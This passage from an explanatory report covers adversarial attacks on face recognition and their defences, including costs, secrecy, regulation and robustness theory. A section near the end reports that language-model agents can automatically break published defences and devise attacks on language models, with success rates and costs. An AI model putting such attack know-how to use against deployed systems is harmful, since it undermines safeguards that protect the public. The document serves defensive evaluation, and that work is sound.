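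A large operator may recompute its templates gradually and search a mixture of old and new ones while it does so. *PoTAS* (Byun, Chang and Moon, 2026) studied such mixtures in image and document search. In two of the upgrades it examined, the new model's best score was higher than the old model's for every query. Ranking all results by raw score therefore always put a recomputed item first, even when the right answer was among the old ones. In a watchlist search, the same problem could lead the system to identify the wrong person.

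Byun and colleagues solve this by rescaling the new scores so that the highest scores from both parts of the gallery have the same average and spread, but they did not test the method on faces. One-to-one verification needs only a record of which network made each template, so the system can use that network and its threshold.

### How rejections become queues

Suppose an airport's automatic gates handle 10,000 travellers a day. The old network has a true match rate of 99.5%, and a more robust one has 97% at the same false match rate. Switching to the robust network raises the number of genuine travellers rejected on the first attempt from 50 a day to 300. If half of them succeed on a second attempt, the number sent to an officer rises from 25 to 150. At three minutes per check, officers spend seven and a half hours a day on these travellers instead of 75 minutes.

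The effect is worse at busy times. In an hour with 1,500 travellers, the gates send an average of 3.75 people to the officer with the old network and 22.5 with the new one. One officer can check 20 an hour, so with the new network the queue keeps growing until the rush ends or a second officer arrives.

A loss of 2.5 percentage points is optimistic for adversarial training. Of the four RobFR networks measured at a false match rate of 0.1%, the best had a true match rate of 51.9%. On the same assumptions, that network would send about 2,400 travellers a day to an officer, enough work for 15 officers on eight-hour shifts.

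Allowing more retries would shorten the queue but also help impostors. Three attempts at a false match rate of 0.1% give an ordinary impostor up to a 0.3% chance of getting in. To bring this back to 0.1%, the operator has to raise the threshold, which rejects more genuine users again.

### Combining defences

Combining several modest defences might give strong protection, but their false rejections can add up, as they do when several networks must all agree. If the network rejects 1% of genuine users, the detector 1.3% and the liveness check 1%, the system can turn away up to 3.3% of them. Shapira and colleagues add that some edits, such as beauty filters, are harmless, so a system that refused every edited photograph would turn away many legitimate users.

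Delays add up when stages run one after another, and multiply when one stage makes another run many times. Averaging the outputs of three networks over 30 random versions of an image takes 90 passes, or 0.9 seconds at 100 passes a second. Purifying each of the 30 versions for 5 seconds would take two and a half minutes.

The added protection can be small. Suppose a system has $k$ detectors whose scores respond to unrelated pixel changes, and the cosine between each detector's gradient and the gradient for fooling the face network is $\rho$. By the linear estimate used earlier for a single detector, evading all of them multiplies the $\ell_2$ change an attacker needs by

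$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-k\rho^2}}.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, one detector increases the change an attacker must make by 5%, and three increase it by 17%. With $\rho = 0.5$, one detector would increase it by 15%, and three would double it. Detectors that respond to similar pixel changes add less.

In 2017, Warren He and colleagues attacked three combinations of defences for image classifiers. Two had parts that were meant to work together, and the third combined separately designed detectors. An attacker who knew all the parts could fool each combination with small changes to the image. The researchers concluded that combining weak defences does not make a strong one.

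Few combinations of defences for face recognition have been tested against such an attacker. Shapira and colleagues tested training on edited faces together with pixel perturbations, and Xie, Luo and Lu tested a face network with a random-piece detector. Deb and colleagues combined a detector with a purifier in FaceGuard, but their attacks were not designed to defeat either one. None of these groups tested adversarial training, a detector and random resizing together. A test of that combination should also include each part alone, because Tramèr and colleagues found that additions to adversarial training often made image classifiers less robust.

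### The work each defence requires

The table assumes a processor that runs a network 100 times a second. The delays for purification and detectors are rough estimates because they depend on the size of the extra model.

| Defence | Added delay | Training | Enrolment work | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | About ten times ordinary training, with nine attack steps | Recompute all templates, reset threshold | Retrain for each new network or kind of attack |
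| JPEG or another simple filter | Almost none | None | Reset threshold; old templates usually still work | Retest when cameras or file formats change |
| Random resizing, 30 versions | 0.3 s | None | Reset threshold; old templates usually still work | Retest users near the threshold |
| Diffusion purification | 0.1–5 s | None for the face network, but needs a diffusion model | Reset threshold, check cleaned faces against old templates | Maintain a second large model |
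| Three networks | 0.02 s | Three networks instead of one | Up to three templates per person, reset threshold | Up to three times as many replacements |
| Detector | 0.01 s, or 0.09 s for nine pieces | One extra network, often small | None | Retrain for new attacks and cameras, handle false alarms |
| 1-Lipschitz network | None | More than ordinary training | Recompute all templates, reset threshold | Check the program that computes the radius |
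| Randomised smoothing, 10,000 copies | 100 s | Usually retraining on noisy photographs | Recompute all templates, reset threshold | Repeat certification after each change |

Simple filters need the least work, but they also added almost no protection against an attacker who knew about them.

### How much does secrecy help?

An operator can keep the weights on its own server instead of shipping them in an app. An attacker without them has to compute the attack on another network and hope that it transfers. Shapira and colleagues measured how well this works with seven undefended face networks. Let $A_{ij}$ be the success rate on network $j$ of images computed on network $i$. With $N = 7$ networks, their transfer score is

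$$T = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ii}}.$$

A score of 1 means that knowing the target's weights doesn't help the attacker. BoundStyle, which edits broad features such as age and pose, scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face. DiffPrivate, which relies partly on faint pixel patterns, scored 0.43 and 0.68. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time with the weights would succeed about 46% of the time without them at a score of 0.76, and about 26% at 0.43.

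These scores may understate the value of secrecy. They come from the largest edits tested, which often left people unable to recognise the face too, and an edit that makes someone look different to people will fool any network. An unusual architecture can also help. Under DiffPrivate, a transformer network matched 49% of LFW pairs when the attacker used that network's weights, but 90% to 97% when the attacker used convolutional networks. Secrecy mattered even more for adversarial glasses in the FACESEC tests. Attacks on the largest ArcFace classifier succeeded 98% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge, and 3% when the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data.

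Hiding the steps before recognition also helps somewhat. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, gave the attacker the ArcFace network's weights but not the system's face detector, the program that finds and crops the face. A different crop shifts and rescales the perturbation, which cut the attacks' success rate by up to 78%, but the rate stayed at 98% or 99% for some pairs of detectors. Attacks that averaged over several detectors and resizing methods transferred up to 27% better. An attacker who has taken a phone app apart also has its face detector, so this secrecy mainly protects servers.

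Secrecy is also hard to restore after a leak. The operator can train a different network, but then has to replace every template again, and attacks computed on the leaked network may still work against the new one.

### Controlling the camera and limiting attempts

An operator who controls the camera and its connection to the network can stop attackers from submitting altered files. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) considers faint changes across the whole image impractical in front of a camera, because they are hard to print and photograph accurately. Control of the camera and connection is realistic at a border gate, but much less so on a customer's own phone, where the customer may be able to feed the app a file in place of the camera's picture.

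Attackers can still use glasses and stickers, but staff can ask people to remove glasses, hats and masks, which takes away much of the area an attacker could use. Steady lighting and a fixed distance improve accuracy for honest users, but also help an attacker predict how a printed pattern will look to the camera.

Limiting the number of attempts helps when an attack is unreliable. In the 2016 glasses experiment, one wearer passed as Clive Owen 16% of the time. If attempts were independent, that wearer would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and an 83% chance in ten. A limit helps less when the attacker uploads an image file, because a white-box attacker can test the image on a copy of the system and submit it only after it works there. Strict limits also let anyone lock a victim out by failing on purpose.

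### A second factor and human review

With a second factor, an impersonator also needs something like the victim's PIN or security key. If an adversarial image works 90% of the time and the attacker has the PIN in 1% of cases, the combined success rate is 0.9%, provided the two are independent. Without a second factor, a defence that halved the image's success rate would still leave it at 45%. The factors are not independent if a thief can get both from one stolen phone. A second factor also does not help against dodging, since someone trying to avoid recognition by a watchlist camera will not enter a PIN.

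Human reviewers can help spot impersonation with faint noise, because the altered photograph still looks like the attacker, not the victim. But staff usually review only people the system has rejected, so they would miss a successful impersonator. If a bank reviewed a random 1% of a million accepted logins a day, at 30 seconds each, the work would take 83 hours a day and catch at most one attack in a hundred. Reviewing only large payments or changes of account details would be a better use of the time.

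People are less reliable when an attacker has edited the whole face. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, participants recognised only 64.8% of same-person pairs at BoundStyle's smallest budget, while the undefended ResNet matched 93.5% on LFW and 84.0% on VGG-Face. Trained examiners might do better than these volunteers, but an operator cannot assume that a manual check will correct the network's mistakes.

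### What rules and standards require

The main European rule is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems need an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples. The article does not specify an attack, perturbation budget or pass mark. It requires providers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but does not require them to declare robust accuracy.

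Many face recognition systems fall outside the Act's high-risk category for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The category therefore includes a watchlist camera that identifies passers-by but not a phone's face unlock.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing a face network with a more robust one might count as a significant change, which could discourage some operators from doing it.

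Technical standards could eventually turn Article 15 into specific tests. According to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, on quality management. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions and aim to inform these standards.

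The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations. It covers evasion, the category that includes adversarial faces, as well as attacks on training data and privacy. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. It gives developers and testers a common vocabulary but doesn't include a test that a product can pass or fail.

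Biometric testing standards are more specific but address other problems. ISO/IEC 19795-1 covers measuring error rates, usually with impostors who do not try to resemble anyone. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers testing liveness checks with objects such as masks and printed photographs. A European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers testing whether a system detects images that an attacker feeds into it in place of the camera's picture. It does not cover whether the face network can withstand a computed perturbation.

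No widely used certification for face recognition appears to require testing against an attack computed from the product's own weights. Buyers who want such a test have to write it into the contract, along with the perturbation budget, the match threshold and a requirement that the tester know every part of the defence.

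## Why does no defence remove the risk?

No defence removes the risk because every defence covers only some changes to a face, attackers can study a finished defence before they act, and face recognition makes mistakes even when nobody tampers with the image. A face recognition product could pass a contractual test at 8 levels and still accept an attacker who wears glasses, edits the photograph or happens to resemble the customer. Some researchers have also argued that robustness and accuracy conflict mathematically, so no engineering could deliver both, but that argument is weaker than it looks.

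### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which robustness and accuracy provably conflict. A classifier has to guess a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It receives one strong feature, which equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

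A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all of them cancels most of the noise. If $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. A 112 by 112 colour crop has 37,632 values, and with that many weak features $\eta$ is only 0.015. An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$, or 0.031, can move every mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, and the average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because such a small change cannot turn +1 into −1.

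Combining both kinds of feature does not solve the problem. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 but whose weak features point to −1. In untouched data, this happens when the label is −1 and the strong feature is misleading, which is 5% of the time. Under attack, it happens when the label is +1 and the attacker has reversed the weak features, which is 95% of the time. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart. If it is right on 99% of untouched inputs, it can answer +1 on at most a fifth of the ambiguous ones, since a fifth of 5% already uses up its 1% of errors. Under attack it is then right at most a fifth of 95% of the time, or 19%. More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's error rate on untouched data is $\delta$,

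$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Unlimited training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the data and not in the training method.

The bound depends heavily on $p$. For faces, $p$ would correspond to the accuracy a network could reach using only features that survive the attack. If that were 99.9%, a network could be 99.9% accurate both with and without an attack, but one that was 99.99% accurate without an attack would be at most 10% accurate under attack. Payment systems need very low error rates, so they could face this trade-off even if most other uses of image recognition did not.

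The value of $p$ for faces is an open question. Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. In a user study by Shapira and colleagues, undefended networks matched more of the unedited same-person pairs than the volunteers did, which fits this idea. However, the volunteers were a convenience sample.

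### The reply from separated data

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real pictures need not behave like this example. Its bell curves overlap, so both labels can produce the same input. Yang and colleagues instead consider data in which any two pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Let $X_i$ be the set of all possible pictures in class $i$. For each class they compute

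$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$$

and choose the class with the smallest value. If an attacker moves a picture by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class. By the triangle inequality it is more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier is still right. On such data, a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust up to $r$ must exist.

The researchers then measured the separation in four image collections, none of them face datasets. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, or 54 levels, so $r$ is 27 levels, more than three times the usual budget of 8. In a collection of photographed house numbers, $r$ is about 12 levels after removing three faulty examples.

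This test is easy to pass, because two pictures are 54 levels apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm if just one of their values differs by that much. Photographs of two different people will almost always differ that much somewhere, so faces would probably pass too. But two photographs of the same person will almost always differ that much as well, so we would learn little from the result about how hard faces are to recognise.

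The theorem also does not show how to train the classifier, which needs every possible picture of each class. An open-set face network may have only one enrolment photograph of a person and no training photographs of them. Yang and colleagues concede that uncollected pictures could include pairs from different classes that are closer together than any in a finite dataset.

They blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy. Their robust networks did much better on training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout to two of the training methods, including TRADES, narrowed this gap and improved both clean and robust accuracy. The measured losses in face recognition could come from similarly poor generalisation, from a real conflict in the data, or from both. The mathematics may therefore explain those losses, but it is a weak reason to think they are permanent.

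### How much more data does robust learning need?

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task in which robustness is achievable but takes many more examples than clean accuracy does. The data form two clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Each coordinate of $\theta$ has a size of about 1, and the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of up to about $d^{1/4}$. A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy.

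The learner can use that example as the classifier's weights. These weights equal $\theta$ plus random errors of size $\sigma$, and on an untouched input the effects of the errors mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, so that the effects add up. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the errors to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attack stops working roughly when $\epsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ falls below 1, which requires

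$$n \approx \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, up to a constant factor, any method's expected robust error is close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and a face crop has 37,632, so $\sqrt{d}$ rises from 55 to 194. By this formula, face crops would need 3.5 times as many examples as CIFAR-10 for the same $\epsilon$. The real factor could be quite different, because the formula assumes that the noise in each coordinate is independent, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related.

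The result also depends on the type of data. In the paper's second model, every feature is either +1 or −1, so rounding each one to the nearer value undoes a small attack. Robust learning then needs no more data than ordinary learning. Handwritten digits somewhat resemble this model because they are almost black and white, but photographs of faces do not.

Schmidt and colleagues found signs of a data shortage on CIFAR-10. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified almost all of its training pictures correctly, but only 47% of new ones. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) add that robust classifiers also need larger models. These requirements make robustness harder to achieve but not impossible, and large companies can collect far more photographs than these researchers had.

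### Every guarantee names the changes it covers

A claim of robustness covers only a stated set of changes to the input, and an attacker can use changes outside that set. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this among the main limits of adversarial training, which holds up under adaptive attacks of the kind used in training, but its robustness does not transfer to other kinds.

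A defence that helps against one attack may not help against a similar one. BoundStyle and DiffPrivate both edit a face while keeping it realistic. Training on adversarial rectangles did not help ResNet against BoundStyle's strongest edits, but Shapira and colleagues found that it raised the share of LFW pairs matched under a strong DiffPrivate attack from 41.7% to 54.6%. A developer who tested only DiffPrivate could wrongly conclude that the defence worked against edited faces in general.

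A guarantee may also apply to the wrong stage of the system. The certificates and most of the tests described earlier cover only bounded changes to the aligned crop, but an attacker who uploads a file changes the photograph from which the system cuts that crop. If a faint change to the photograph makes the system place the eyes one pixel further left, the whole crop shifts, and many of its pixel values may change by far more than 8 levels. A guarantee for the complete system would have to cover face detection and alignment too.

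Developers can train on more kinds of change, as StyleAT does by combining edits with pixel noise. The ideal set would contain every change that leaves the person recognisable, but nobody can define it with a formula. This limit on guarantees is much firmer than the supposed conflict between robustness and accuracy, because it does not depend on any assumption about the data.

### When people cannot tell who it is

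When an attack changes a face heavily, it is unclear whether the edited image should still count as a match. In the user study by Shapira and colleagues, participants recognised only a third of same-person pairs as the same person at BoundStyle's largest budget, and 47.0% at DiffPrivate's.

At that BoundStyle budget, the StyleAT-trained ResNet accepted more of the edited faces than people did. The researchers count every such match as correct because the edit began with a photograph of the right person, but people rejected the match about two-thirds of the time. To score 100% on this test, a network would have to accept faces that most people take for somebody else, and it might then also accept real strangers who look like the edited face.

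Only large edits make it unclear who is in a picture. People can still identify a face when noise changes its pixel values by two levels, so if that noise fools a network, unclear identity does not explain the error.

### The attacker moves second

A developer has to choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then examine it for as long as they like. Write $L(f,a)$ for the harm that attack $a$ does to defence $f$. For any set of defences and attacks,

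$$\min_f \max_a L(f,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \min_f L(f,a).$$

On the left, the defender chooses $f$ first and the attacker responds, as with a released product. On the right, the attack is fixed and the defender responds, as when a developer trains a detector on known attacks. The harm on the left is at least as large and often much larger, which is why so many detectors did well until somebody designed an attack against them.

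Designing an adaptive attack, one tailored to a particular defence, used to require an expert's time. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this work, but agents built on language models can now do part of it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents could break published defences for image classifiers. Some of the defences were in their original research code, and experts had rewritten others as teaching exercises.

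| Agent | Original research code | Teaching exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% broken | 75% broken |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% broken | 79% broken |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% broken | 87% broken |

In an earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), each attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the language model, and the best agent broke 11 of 51 defences in research code. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half its clean accuracy.

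The defences that survived were not necessarily secure. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacked. Some other defences may have survived because they are partly robust. For example, a classifier with 87% clean accuracy and 47% robust accuracy would count as unbroken. The agents' successes may also overstate their ability, since experts had already published attacks on some of the defences and the language models may have seen those attacks in training. However, giving agents the attack papers did not raise their success rate by much.

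Newer models outperform all of those in the table, so current success rates are probably higher. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks that succeeded up to 80% of the time on one language model and up to 100% on another, compared with 48% and 82% for the best earlier methods. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents a written recipe for testing medical prediction models. Agents based on two of the three language models completed all 18 of their runs, at total costs of $8 and $12. Following a recipe is much easier than designing an attack for an unfamiliar defence, so this result mainly shows that routine testing has become cheap.

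A rough comparison suggests that an agent can make a tailored attack much cheaper. If running the agent costs $4 per defence and it breaks a third of them, the average cost per broken defence is $12. A specialist who charges $100 an hour and needs a 40-hour week would cost $4,000. The $12 is an average over many defences, however, and the agent may fail against a particular one no matter how often the attacker runs it. The attacker must also obtain the weights first, and none of these defences protected a face recognition system. Still, a developer can no longer assume that a defence is safe because breaking it would take an expert too long.

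Developers can use the same agents, and *Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least face an automated attack of this kind before anyone trusts it. Attackers still have an advantage, because they can try again when a better language model appears. The operator may be running the same face network by then, since replacing it means recomputing every template. Only a proof of robustness removes this advantage, and it covers only perturbations within the certified radius.

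### Strangers who already match

An attacker can always submit an unaltered photograph, so no defence against tampering can reduce an impersonator's chance of success below the system's ordinary false match rate.

A bank's rate of one in 100,000 seems safe, but an attacker with the weights does not have to pick a stranger at random. They can compute the embeddings of many strangers' photographs and look for one that matches a picture of the victim. In a collection of 100,000 people, the chance that at least one matches is about

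$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.63,$$

and a collection of a million would contain about ten matches on average. Nobody has altered these photographs, so neither a detector of adversarial images nor a network that resists pixel changes would stop them.

The operator can lower the false match rate to make it harder for an attacker to find a stranger's photograph that the system accepts. A tenfold cut means the attacker needs a collection ten times as large, but the system then rejects more genuine users. A stranger's photograph is also useless at a supervised camera, where the stranger would have to appear in person.

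### What is impossible and what nobody has achieved yet

No useful face recognition system can be robust at every possible image. Such a system accepts some images and rejects others, and any accepted image can be turned into a rejected one by changing one colour value by one level at a time. For a 112 by 112 crop this takes at most 9.6 million steps, and the decision must change at one of them. The images just before and after that step differ by one level in one colour value, yet the system accepts one and rejects the other.

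The point where a network's decision flips from one person to another may be a blend of their faces that no camera would record, so a defence only has to keep the boundary away from photographs of real people. The theorems of Tsipras, Schmidt and their colleagues don't rule this out for faces, because they concern invented data that may or may not resemble photographs. However, the theorem of Yang and colleagues doesn't show that a network could learn to do it for people it has never seen. Nobody has built a face network that withstands changes of up to 8 levels in every pixel value, accepts only one impostor in 100,000 and rejects few genuine users, but one may be possible.
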